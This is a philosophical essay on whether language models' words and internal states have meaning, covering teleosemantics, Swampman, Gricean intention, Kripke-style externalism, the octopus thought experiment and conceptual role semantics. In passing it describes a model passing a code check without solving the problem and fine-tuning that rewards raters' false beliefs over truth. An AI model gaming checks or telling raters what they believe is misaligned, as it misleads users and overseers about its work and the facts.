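The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued against this kind of view in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021). He held that a system trained only to predict text performs only linguistic tasks, so its states can't represent the objects that language describes. He was more hopeful about chatbots, because they may perform tasks that concern the world outside language. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models* (2025) treats confinement to text as the main challenge,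 but argues that text-only models may still represent the world if they have the right sort of internal structure and it plays the right role.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, works within teleosemantics and agrees with Butlin about pre-training. It argues that a pre-trained model's activations represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words turn up together. This fits pre-training, which tests predictions against what somebody actually wrote. If everyone had written that bats can't fly, that would be one of the 1,000 facts in the example, and it would be just as easy to store.

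The Othello-GPT example doesn't rebut this point, because a list of legal moves completely determines the board position. A network can't track the moves perfectly and be wrong about the position. But text about bats doesn't determine what bats do, because the writers could all be mistaken. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that people in fact write that bats fly because bats do fly, so bats help explain why the stored fact is useful for prediction. That is true, but the explanation would work equally well if it stopped at what people write. The case for prediction alone is therefore strongest for games and other subjects in which the text determines the facts, as Coelho Mollo and Millière largely accept.

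### Cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding cameras or a body to a system does not by itself solve the problem, and that a system can represent the world without either. They imagine a device that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does over a lifetime, and a model that learns to continue such recordings. The model would richly link the word "bat" to sights and sounds, but it would still only be predicting the next stretch of a recording, as a language model predicts the next stretch of text.

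Coelho Mollo and Millière consider CLIP, a network that learned to match images with their captions, a poor candidate for meaning because its training gave it no function that involves the world. They reach the same verdict on SayCan, a robot in which a language model breaks a spoken request into simple steps for the machinery to carry out. The model doesn't learn from whether the robot succeeds, so in their view the body adds nothing to what the model's states represent. They write that newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics are different, because training keeps some internal states because they help the robot choose actions that succeed.

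Their verdict on CLIP is hard to reconcile with their case for prediction alone. If tracking the board is an efficient way to predict moves, then tracking the animals in photographs should be an efficient way to match photographs with captions. Either CLIP has some states about animals, or efficiency isn't enough to give a state its function. Their verdict on SayCan is easier to defend, because the robot's actions never change the model.

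### When the raters are wrong about bats

Many people believe that bats are blind, which is false. Suppose a developer asks raters to compare "No, bats are blind" with "Yes, bats can see", and 80 out of 100 prefer the false answer. A standard reward model gives each answer a score r, such that

P(raters prefer "blind" to "see") = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_blind − r_see))

For this to equal 0.8, the difference between the scores has to be the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. The language model then trains on these scores, with a limit on how far it may move from its earlier behaviour. In the usual formula, full training multiplies the odds of the false answer by

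e^((r_blind − r_see) / β)

Here β sets the strength of the limit. If β is 1, the factor is 4, so a model that used to give the two answers equally often will give the false one four times as often as the true one. The calculation does not depend on whether bats can see. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism* (2024) makes the general point that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply the text and the ratings, and that people can easily distort those truths.

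On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the state behind the answer wrongly represents bats as blind. The 2026 conference paper argues instead that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs, as they appear in texts and ratings. If so, the state correctly represents what people think about bats. The table gives the answer that training would favour in each of four situations.

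| | Most raters think bats are blind | Most raters think bats can see |
|---|---|---|
| Bats are blind | "Bats are blind" | "Bats can see" |
| Bats can see | "Bats are blind" | "Bats can see" |

The favoured answer depends on what the raters believe about bats rather than on the facts about bats. Raters' beliefs are mostly true, so suppose they are right about 950 of 1,000 questions. A model that tracked the facts would please them 950 times, and one that tracked their beliefs would please them every time. Training would therefore favour the second model wherever the two gave different answers during training.

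Millikan can say that the frog's signal means food, and that signaling at a pellet is a mistake, because a pellet doesn't nourish the frog. For a language model, reward takes the place of nourishment, and the false answer earns as much reward as a true one would, or more. Her version of teleosemantics therefore helps less with the raters' mistake.

However, the same argument could give the wrong result for a child. If a teacher praises a child for writing that bats are blind, everyone concludes that the child is wrong about bats, not that the child has correctly represented the teacher's opinion. One could answer that the child also has other experience with animals and a brain that evolved to deal with them. But the model was also trained on zoologists' writing, and it uses what it learned about bats to answer hundreds of other questions. The part of its state that picks out bats might therefore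 refer to the animals, even if one bad round of ratings led the model to associate it with "blind". The example is good evidence that ratings alone set a standard of human belief, but weaker evidence that nothing in the model is about bats.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think worries about exactly what a state represents are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. They also suggest that a model's contents may be "alien" and not match any human concept. This is a reasonable way to treat the frog, whose signal may have no exact translation, but it is less satisfying here, because whether the state is true or false depends on which reading is correct.

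The conference paper argues that a system can have competence that bears on the world, at least in the case of understanding, without having states directed at the world. On that view, the model could still understand the sentence about bats. Many teleosemanticists would find this odd, though Coelho Mollo and Millière also distinguish representation from understanding.

### Swampman and the accidental network

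If content depends on history, one of two physically identical things could have content while the other has none. The American philosopher Donald Davidson described such a case in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact replica of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it doesn't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and that it can't mean what he means by "house", because it never learned the word.

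Davidson's Swampman example tests the theory, though Davidson wasn't a teleosemanticist. Swampman has no evolutionary ancestors and has learned nothing, so none of its states has a function, and on Millikan's or Dretske's theory it has no thoughts when it first appears. Many people find this absurd. Teleosemanticists usually reply that their theory is about what representation is in actual creatures, and that intuitions about fantastic accidents are poor evidence against it, much as intuitions about a liquid that merely looks like water are poor evidence about chemistry.

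A computer that fills a file with random digits could, by chance, produce the exact weights of a trained language model. For a model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance is one in 2 to the power of 1.6 trillion. Given the same question and the same random draws during sampling, the accidental network would print "Bats are mammals that can fly", and every experiment on its activations would give the same result as in the trained model.

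By the two conditions of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, its activations would represent nothing, because no chain of causes connects them with bats and nothing selected them. This seems less shocking than Swampman, perhaps because few people feel sure that even the trained model has thoughts. It doesn't follow that copies of a real model lack content. When a company copies a model's weights to a thousand servers, each copy has those weights because the original had them, and training explains why the original had them.

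An engineer could predict both networks with the same calculation, which raises the question of what content adds. The teleosemanticist can answer that the training history explains why the trained network's answers fit the world, which the calculation doesn't. The accidental network's answers fit by luck. This difference is real, but it concerns only how the networks got their abilities. Someone who thinks content should explain what a network can do now will look to its structure, which is the same in both.

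The accidental network also wouldn't lack content for long if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that models can acquire functions during a conversation. Once a user typed in a few colour words with their numbers, some of its activations could begin to represent colours. This makes the verdict on the network more acceptable, but it also makes content seem rather easy to acquire, since a few lines of typing would give the network what the original got from trillions of words of training.

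### Whose purpose training serves

People choose the text, the objective and the raters used to train a model, so its content may still derive from them, which the appeal to a history of selection was supposed to avoid. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, describes a chain in which evolution shaped people, people shaped the training algorithm, and the algorithm shaped the model. The post holds that the theory need not require every purpose to go back to evolution.

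In a comment below Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post about their paper, Wojciech Kryszak compares language models with PID controllers, devices that hold an oven's temperature or a motor's speed at a set level. An engineer tunes the controller until it works well, so its states, like those of a language model, are there because they guide successful behaviour. Kryszak asks whether it matters that engineers understand the controller almost completely and the language model hardly at all, since a human judges the success of both.

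The difference between designing a state and training one matters to whether its content is derived in Haugeland's sense, which requires that somebody had the same content first. An engineer who designs an oven controller thinks about the oven's temperature when choosing what the controller should measure. Nobody thought about the millions of states inside a language model or gave any of them a content. Training a model is more like breeding dogs. A shepherd breeds the dogs that herd well, but nobody assigns a meaning to the state in a dog's brain that responds to a straying sheep. That state can be about sheep in its own right. So training can be a natural process that serves a maker's purpose, and that purpose doesn't automatically make the resulting content derived, as a road sign's is.

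Breeding also differs from rating because the shepherd picks the dogs that bring the sheep in, while raters judge answers about bats without observing any bats. The developer wants truth but the training rewards approval, so a defender of the argument from fine-tuning has to choose which one sets the standard. If it is what the developer wants, then "bats are blind" is a mistake, but the standard comes from somebody's intention, as it does with a clock. A standard set by what the training rewarded doesn't depend on anyone's intention, but the false answer meets it.

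The two standards agree when something other than opinion decides the reward. Developers also train models on programming problems, for which software runs the model's program and checks the result. A program that crashes earns nothing, even if people expected it to run. A model may sometimes find a way to pass the check without solving the problem, though. Similarly, a robot can be rewarded only when its hand lifts a cup. These kinds of training are the best candidates for giving a machine states that are about programs or cups in their own right. The equivalent for bats would be training that rewarded a model for finding real bats.

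## Whether words need a speaker's intentions or only a community's use

A language model's sentence about bats might mean something even if no state inside the model is about bats. English speakers gave "bat" its meanings long before anyone built the model, and the model may only need to use their word. Philosophers who think so are usually externalists, who appeal to facts outside the speaker, such as a word's history in a community. Their opponents think a string of letters has a meaning only if somebody means something by it.

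### What a speaker intends

The British philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of speaker meaning in a 1957 article. Roughly, someone means something by an utterance if they intend it to produce a belief in an audience, and intend the audience to form the belief partly by recognising that intention. One of his examples shows why he added the second condition. A murderer leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene so that a detective will suspect that man. The murderer intends to produce a belief but hopes the detective won't notice the intention, and he hasn't told the detective anything. Grice also hoped to explain what words and sentences mean in terms of what speakers mean by them.

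By Grice's standard, a model would need intentions about other people's minds. Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask for less than this, but they think models lack even what they ask for. Their argument has two premises:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if the right intentions and other attitudes lie behind it.
2. Language models can't plausibly have those attitudes.

They conclude that everything a language model prints is literally meaningless, however useful it may be.

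Their main support for the first premise is an imagined case. A speaker called Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to be talking about the sports bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention determined what she said, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

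Pronouns raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," both "she" and "her" could refer to either woman, which gives four readings. Perhaps the most natural is that Maya wore her own glasses, but less so once we learn that Sita can't see far without hers. The word "tall" needs a standard of comparison. A five-year-old boy who measures 130 cm is quite tall for his age, since the average is between 102 and 109 cm, but short for a human being. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the speaker's intention determines the reading in each case, so if a model has no intention, nothing determines the reading and the model hasn't said anything in particular.

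They then argue that every word is in the same position. Marks have no meaning of their own, and the conventions that give them one vary from place to place. "Boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean the storage space at the back of a car. So the meaning of "There is something in the boot" depends on which English Sita is speaking, and they think only her intention can settle that. They don't think speakers can mean whatever they like. In Toronto, Sita can't use the sentence to talk about a car, because she has no reason to think her audience will understand. But she still has to attach her words to a particular set of conventions.

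The window case shows that an intention can prevail over the surroundings when the two conflict, but not what happens when there is no intention. If the parties to a contract agree on a delivery date, that date binds them, but if they don't mention one, many legal systems require delivery within a reasonable time and the contract remains valid. Similarly, the topic of a conversation might determine what a word means unless a speaker's intention overrides it. In that case, "bats" in an answer about mammals would refer to the animals, whatever produced the answer.

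Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that the topic is only evidence of what a speaker meant, and that without a speaker it is evidence of nothing. But the first premise then relies on a view of context that philosophers dispute even for human speech. Una Stojnić, for example, has argued that conventions of discourse settle what a pronoun refers to, independently of the speaker's intentions.

### Whether a model could have the intentions

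The attitudes that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of speakers can be implicit, meaning that they show in what someone does even if the person couldn't put them into words. Speakers therefore don't have to make a deliberate decision about every word. For example, Sita has a separate concept for each sort of bat. If a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends the animal.

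A model's case, then, depends on what leads it to print "Bats". Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that nothing suitable does. The first is that tokens don't match units of meaning. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, give the example of "motionlessness", which the software for GPT-4 splits into "motion" and "lessness". Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that information about which units have meanings is lost. But the software can rejoin the tokens to recover the original text exactly. Someone reading English also starts from letters, most of which mean nothing. We would have to study the trained network to learn whether its later states regroup the pieces into words, because the way the text was split doesn't determine this.

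Their second reason is that "bat" has a single vector, which is true only of its entry vector. That vector also isn't what makes the model print the word. The question "Which mammals fly?" doesn't contain "bat", so when the model starts its answer, it has no vector for that word to work on. It uses the final vector at the end of the question, which we can call h. Every token t in the vocabulary has an output vector u_t, and the model scores each token by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results:

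score(t) = u_t · h

The higher a token's score, the more probable it is. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, the first for talk of animals and the second for talk of sport, and the output vector for "bats" is (1, 1). The state h might be (4, 0) after the question about mammals and (0, 4) after a question about what cricketers hit the ball with. The token scores 4 both times, but from different states. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, which rarely divide by topic so neatly. Still, if the thought behind Sita's word determines what she means, the comparable thing in a model is the state that produces its token, and that state can differ depending on which sort of bat the question is about.

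Context can also affect what a pronoun refers to. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention allows a model to connect "it" with "class" rather than "student".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still deny that any such state is a concept. They observe that networks of the same design process images and proteins, and that nothing available to such a network indicates whether its vectors encode language or the brain activity of a fish. That may be true of the design, but people have concepts even though nerve cells in the eye and the ear send similar impulses and no single brain cell can distinguish the two. We need to examine the whole trained system, using a theory of content, before we can say whether it has concepts.

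They also compare a model with Sita when someone asks her how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She understands the names, remembers that the F train stops near the university and puts this into words. The model, they write, only calculates which tokens are likely to follow which. The comparison is uneven because they describe Sita's thoughts but the model's arithmetic, and a description of Sita's neurons wouldn't mention the university either.

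Their last reason concerns the random draw of tokens. Engineers control it with a number called the temperature, written T below. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens is

P(Bats) / P(Birds) = e^((score of Bats − score of Birds) / T)

Suppose "Bats" scores 3 more than "Birds". At a temperature of 1, "Bats" is about 20 times as likely to be chosen. At 0.7, near the setting that Hattiangadi and Schoubye say works best, it is 73 times as likely, and at 1.5 only 7 times. They point out that the wordings Sita chooses between all express the same belief, whereas a model's random draws can lead to contradictory answers. Contradictory answers do count against attributing a belief to the model. But if engineers set the temperature to zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not conclude that the model had then acquired intentions, so the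 randomness can't be essential to their case.

Their remaining argument, that models only ever learn to predict tokens, commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. None of these technical reasons rules out implicit intentions of the kind Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe. But nothing here shows that models have such intentions either, so a defence of the printed sentence would be safer if it didn't depend on them.

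### Names that pass from speaker to speaker

Externalists offer such a defence by rejecting the first premise, or at least a strong version of it. The American philosopher Saul Kripke developed the most influential account of names in lectures of 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. Koch adapts one of Kripke's arguments against description theories of names. In Koch's version, Martha has lived for years in an isolated community in the South Pacific and has never heard of Barack Obama. The first person to mention him to her is a conspiracy theorist, who claims that Obama was not born in the United States. Obama doesn't fit the only description she has of him, yet she can ask whether he is still alive, and her question is about him.

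In Kripke's account, parents name a baby and talk about the child to friends, and the name then spreads from person to person, as if along a chain. Someone who picks up the name "Feynman" in the marketplace can refer to the physicist even without being able to tell him from other physicists, because the chain connects the speaker with Feynman.

Hilary Putnam extended this approach to words for kinds of thing. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but held that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other English speakers can tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid that looks and tastes like water has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on Earth used "water" for H2O and their twins used it for XYZ, though nothing in their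 beliefs distinguished the two.

In 2024, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied these ideas to language models in *Do language models' words refer?* In their example, a man called Luke texts a friend that Peano proved arithmetic is incomplete. Luke has read this in an article and knows nothing else about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Kurt Gödel proved the result, so Luke's message is false. But it is a false claim about Peano, so the name must refer to him. If ants happened to wear a path in the shape of the same sentence, they would not have said anything about anyone. The text used to train a model is like Luke's article, because its words already have a history of referring to things. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that this history may be enough for a model's words to refer too.

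Unlike a model, Luke intends to pass on what he read, and that difference might matter. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any intention speakers need here must be very slight, such as a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, which few people could put into words. They don't claim to have a clear argument that models can have such an intention, but they see none that models can't.

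Cappelen and Dever go further in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They warn against assuming that theories built around human speakers apply unchanged to machines, and they try to remove the speaker's attitudes from the theory altogether. They propose that a system can denote whatever object is the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training.

Cappelen and Dever's principle works much better for a model's states in context than for spellings. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 uses of "bat" in the training text concern sports equipment and 400 concern the animal. The dominant source for the spelling is then the equipment, so "Bats are mammals that can fly" comes out false. Now suppose that where "mammal" occurs nearby, 99 of every 100 uses concern the animal. If we look for the dominant source of whatever leads the model to print "bat" after a question about mammals,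 we get the animal, and the sentence is true.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a harder case. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and if the famous boxer is the dominant source of the name, then a message telling another Muhammad his credit score would seem to refer to the boxer. Context doesn't fully solve this problem, because the customer may not appear in the training text. Koch's account handles the case better, because he allows that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user's message. The name then refers to the person the user was talking about, though only within that chat.

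### Words as public property

Grindrod thinks it is a mistake to look inside the model for what gives its words meaning. He turns to theories of public language, starting with the British philosopher Gareth Evans's. Evans's best-known example is "Madagascar", which was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood it as the name of the island and passed that use on. Polo presumably intended to use the name as others did, but its reference changed anyway, so intending to preserve a name's reference isn't enough to preserve it.

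Evans later described a name as part of a practice in which speakers associate a body of information with the thing named. "Producers" have dealings with the thing and can add to the information. "Consumers" only draw on it, as everyone alive today does when using the name "Aristotle". Grindrod proposes that language models are consumers of every word they use. On this view, their sentences are meaningful, but their sentences about bats depend on people who have encountered bats, just as a historian's sentences about Aristotle depend on people who met him.

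Evans himself thought that using a name requires an intention to take part in its practice, mainly because one sign can belong to several practices. Grindrod would drop this requirement, and he suggests that later events could determine which practice a word belongs to. If a model mentions "bats" and the user then asks "Which caves do they live in?", the word meant the animals. This gives the right answer here, but some conversations end too soon. If a model prints "There is a bat in the hall" and nobody reads it, no later event can determine whether "bat" meant the animal or the equipment.

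The other theory Grindrod applies is Ruth Millikan's, which holds that words have functions much as hearts do. People go on using a word because the exchange benefits both speakers and hearers, and each new use inherits the word's function from earlier ones. A statement's function is to give hearers true beliefs, and it keeps that function even when it misleads them. The function depends on the word's line of descent, not on what the speaker had in mind. A model's sentence has such a descent because training adapted the model to how people use words, whereas the ant's track has none because nobody's use of words helps to explain its shape.

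Grindrod thinks this explains why a language model uses words meaningfully while a very simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one does not. But the simple program also prints "bat" because people have used it, so each of its words seems to have the right descent. Millikan's theory appears to distinguish the two programs only at the level of sentences, where a language model responds to far more of what made people's combinations of words useful. Lederman and Mahowald reached a similar conclusion about randomly chosen words.

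Emma Borg also argues that a model's sentences have meaning by deference to the community. According to Millière and Buckner, she attributes this meaning to sentence types and denies that the model has the original intentionality required for agency or conscious understanding. In 2008 she had already pointed out that Grice could be right that intentions created conventions without every later speaker needing those intentions. The first people to drive on the left may have had to agree to do so, but a driver today, or a driverless car, only has to keep to the left.

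### Whether a borrower must intend to keep the reference

Kripke thought that a name passes along a chain of speakers, and that each person who receives it must intend to use it with the same reference. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark doesn't preserve its reference. Mallory, whom Koch quotes, concludes that a model's output isn't part of such a chain, because no intentional repetition connects it with the training text. *Does ChatGPT refer?* (2025) describes a similar view, on which we can read ChatGPT's answers as meaningful only in the way that diviners read the future in sheep's livers.

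Koch shows that the requirement is ambiguous. The borrower might need to intend the particular person, or merely to intend whoever the others mean. A weaker reading requires only that the borrower not intend to use the name differently. It is also unclear whether the requirement applies when someone first learns a name or each time they use it. If models have no mental states, as Koch assumes, they fail both versions that require an intention but trivially pass the weaker one, since something without intentions can't intend to depart from anyone's usage.

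Kripke's aardvark is a useful test of Koch's proposal that a model's design takes the place of a speaker's intention. If a user tells a chatbot that Napoleon is her aardvark and asks what to feed him, the chatbot may reply that Napoleon should have termites. The name in that reply surely doesn't refer to the emperor, although nearly all the training text used it for him. So the design can't just be to continue the usage in the training data. Koch's point about names in chat messages suggests instead that the developers built the model to continue whichever usage the conversation has established.

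Pepp thinks that nothing needs to replace the intention. As Millière and Buckner report her view, mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a reference, and she supports this with involuntary references and with what children can do. Someone who mutters "Napoleon" while asleep hasn't decided to follow anybody's usage, and a small child can use a name without thinking about how others use it.

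Koch's and Pepp's accounts seem to differ on a parrot that learned "Napoleon" from an owner who was talking about the emperor, and that has no rival use in mind. Koch's account gives no reason to say that the parrot's word refers, because nobody designed the parrot to continue a practice. On Pepp's account, it seems the word could refer. That sounds odd, but Pepp distinguishes what a speaker means from what a word means in the language, so she can say that the word refers to the emperor while the parrot means nothing by it.

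Hattiangadi and Schoubye have two replies to externalists. First, a general intention to belong to a community might make Sita's words English, but she needs a more specific intention to mean one sort of bat rather than another. Second, even someone who defers to others has a concept of the thing. In their version of the Peano example, Lucy acquires a concept of Peano from a webpage, and if she later names an aardvark "Peano", she acquires another concept to go with that name. They hold that models can't do anything like this.

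The first reply works against Mandelkern and Linzen, whose argument was about names with one obvious bearer. It has less force against Koch or Grindrod, who can say that the rest of the conversation settles which sort of bat is meant. The second reply brings back the question of how the model works, because a chatbot that has read about an aardvark called Napoleon also answers differently from one that has read about Waterloo. It is an open question whether the states behind those answers count as concepts, but the difference is of the kind that Hattiangadi and Schoubye say a model lacks.

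### Why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that Mandelkern and Linzen can't explain reference by a word's history alone. He notes that Kripke made the borrower's intention part of what connects the links in a word's chain of use, and that people who leave it out need something to replace it. He says the history of "water" on Earth explains why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, since there was no XYZ here. But it doesn't explain why the word doesn't refer to oxygen, because every sample of water that people named or drank also contained oxygen. Similarly, every encounter with a bat was an encounter with a mammal, so we need a reason why "bat" doesn't mean mammal.

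Ostertag disputes the claim that ordinary speakers defer to chemists who apply "water" only to H2O. He argues that chemists don't use the word so uniformly. A chemist who asks for warm water to keep a reaction at a certain temperature will accept any ordinary sample, but the same request would mean something stricter in an isotope-sensitive experiment. Ostertag thinks an externalist could say which use the rest of us defer to only by appealing to the beliefs and abilities that the theory was supposed to do without.

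Ostertag is right that bare causal contact isn't enough. But a word's history also includes the times people refused to apply it. Air contains oxygen and nobody calls it water, and people who knew dogs well didn't call them bats. Chemists' varying standards show that "water" has an imprecise boundary, but not that it might refer to oxygen. People had to be able to tell things apart to create this pattern, but for a language model, they did so before it existed. Ostertag's question is mainly about how "water" came to refer to H2O, whereas a model only has to take over a word whose reference people have already settled.

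His point about the borrower's intention therefore matters more for language models. He accepts that their words could in principle refer if models can have the right intentions, or if reference doesn't depend on deferring to others, but he doubts that either condition holds.

### Words that have no chain

Baggio and Murphy object to externalism from the opposite position, internalism. They think that what words mean depends on the minds of the people using them, and that people, rather than words, refer to things. They still see why externalism attracts people. If a model prints that Peano taught in Bologna, we want to call this false, and it is hard to see how it could be false if "Peano" refers to no one.

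They point out that Kripke's and Putnam's examples are names and words for natural kinds, which make up a small part of any language. It is hard to say what "democracy" or "love" would trace back to. "Here" normally refers to where the speaker is, but a language model has no obvious location, and if it prints "us", it isn't clear whom the word includes. This limits what Mandelkern and Linzen's argument can establish, but it doesn't affect the sentence about bats, because "bats" and "mammals" are words for natural kinds. Koch, too, claims only that names and similar words refer. Grindrod's approach covers more of the language, because Millikan's theory applies to every word that people keep using, but he admits that words such as "that" need much more work.

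Another of their arguments concerns one event in which John and James chase each other. We might say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but unathletically. They argue that no event could be both skilful and unskilful, so these words must reflect how people think and not features of the event. An externalist can reply that the event consists of two chases, one by each man, and only James's was skilful.

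They also imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences. They think its output, however fluent, would obviously have no philosophical importance. Mandelkern and Linzen could agree, because the ants' trails have no history of referring to anything. The example would even support their view, since a model trained on Wikipedia could have the same weights and differ only in the history of its text.

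Baggio and Murphy suggest that a model's text can be about electrons even if neither the model nor its words refer to them. They mean that the text has the subject matter it would have if a person had written it. This is close to what the externalists wanted. If a model prints that electrons have a positive charge, and the text is about electrons, we can say that the text is wrong. Part of the remaining disagreement is over whether to call this relation "reference".

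### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides disagree most directly about the first of the four opening questions, whether the string has its ordinary English meaning, and much less about whether the model means anything by it.

| | Does the string have its English meaning? | Does the model mean anything by it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No | No |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Probably, for names and words like "water" | They leave it open |
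| Koch | Yes, for names and similar words | No, by assumption |
| Grindrod | Yes | His argument doesn't require it |
| Borg | Yes, for sentence types | No, if that takes original intentionality |
| Pepp | Yes | No |
| Baggio and Murphy | Only through people's interpretation | No |

None of the externalists' arguments about public words shows that a model has states about bats or understands the sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models store information about things in the world because they need this for their second premise, but someone could accept this denial and still think the printed words are English.

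The externalists have the better case that a model's sentence "Bats are mammals that can fly" has meaning, because the user asked in English about mammals and only one reading fits. Their case is weaker for "She was wearing her red glasses", because a community's use of "she" and "her" doesn't determine whose glasses they were. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that such a sentence from a model is meaningless. But it has only a few candidate readings, all about a woman and some glasses. A novelist might write the same sentence without deciding whose glasses they were, and readers would call it ambiguous rather than meaningless.

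## The view that meaning lies in relations among words and concepts

A sentence that a model prints using the word "bat" could be meaningful because of how English speakers use the word, even if the model had learned nothing about what it means. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a model couldn't learn what a word means from text. Their opponents think that a word's meaning consists largely in its relations to other words and concepts, and text contains a great deal of evidence about those relations.

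### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. This works for small talk. Then an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks B for help. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" or "stick" with the things they refer to, so Bender and Koller think it would have no useful advice to give.

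Bender and Koller define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between forms and communicative intents, or a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker wants to achieve with it. To understand e is to work out i. Intents concern things outside language. For example, someone who says "Could you open the window?" wants a window open. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

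The definitions imply that the training data contains forms without the intents paired with them. It may still be possible to infer the intents, just as astronomers can work out what a star is made of without a sample. The conclusion therefore also requires that forms carry too little information about intents, which the bear example is meant to make plausible. But the octopus has overheard only two people, who may never have discussed bears. A current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears because people have written a lot about them. Bender and Koller can reply that giving sensible advice isn't understanding as they define it, but then the octopus's failure to give such advice isn't evidence that it lacks understanding.

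*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split about evenly over whether a model trained only on text could understand language.

### Meaning as a role

Conceptual role semantics offers a different definition of meaning. Its clearest example is "and", which logic courses explain with two rules:

- From "A" and "B", infer "A and B".
- From "A and B", infer "A", and likewise "B".

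If speakers of an unfamiliar language used a word in exactly this pattern, we would translate it as "and" without looking for an object it stands for.

The theory also suits expressions that have no referent. Physics rules out a perpetual motion machine, yet people know that it would need no fuel and that any design for one must contain a mistake. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use this phrase and others to argue that reference can't be the general source of words' meaning. They also consider "postage stamp". A stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or consist of a scent that intelligent ants put on their letters. These share a role, which is that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

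The example of the machine is weaker than it looks, because "motion" and "machine" do refer to things, and the phrase could get its meaning from its parts. "Phlogiston" is a better example because it is a single word. Chemists once used it for a substance they thought burning released, but no such substance exists. Still, a few words that refer to nothing don't show that reference is unimportant to the meaning of "bat".

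The philosopher Ned Block gave the theory one of its best-known defences in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986). His later encyclopedia entry, *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997), describes the meaning of a representation as its role in the cognitive life of an agent, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. This role includes what the representation would do in other circumstances as well as what it does. So a person's concept of a bat includes a readiness to infer that a newly discovered species of bat feeds its young on milk, even if nobody ever discovers one.

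### What a word's company reveals

Piantadosi and Hill argue that language models probably learn many such roles. They hold that to find out whether a model has learned them, we have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. They think a model can learn these relations from text because people's concepts produced the text, just as one can work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements because gravity produced them.

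Text contains only part of what people think, but a partial record can be enough to learn a lot from. Piantadosi and Hill cite work from 1980 in which researchers reconstructed the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a series of measurements of just one. They also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, yet it often arranged the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. These examples show that we can't assume in advance that text contains too little to learn from. But people seldom write down what everybody knows, and the examples don't tell us how much text contains.

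Linguists had a simpler version of the idea long before language models. Schüle traces it to Zellig Harris in 1954: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Suppose we count how often three words occur near "wings", "night" and "sit", leaving out cricket:

| | wings | night | sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| bat | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| owl | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| chair | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each row is a vector of length 10. A common measure of similarity, the cosine, multiplies matching entries, adds the results and divides by the two lengths:

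similarity(bat, owl) = (6 × 8 + 8 × 6 + 0 × 0) / (10 × 10) = 0.96

The similarity of "bat" and "chair" is 0. Counts of neighboring words are a crude guide to meaning, since "hot" and "cold" appear near many of the same words, although nothing is both hot and cold at once. A language model also responds to word order and the rest of the passage, so it can learn that "hot" rules out "cold".

### Placing towns on a map from their distances

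A small calculation shows how much structure relations can carry. Suppose someone finds a table of distances between four towns, with letters in place of names:

| | K | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 140 km | 130 km | 50 km |
| L | 140 km | 0 | 150 km | 90 km |
| M | 130 km | 150 km | 0 | 120 km |
| N | 50 km | 90 km | 120 km | 0 |

Put K anywhere on a sheet of paper and L 140 km to its right. N must lie on the line between them, 50 km from K, because 50 + 90 = 140. If M is x km to the right of K and y km above it, then

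x = (130² + 140² − 150²) / (2 × 140) = 50

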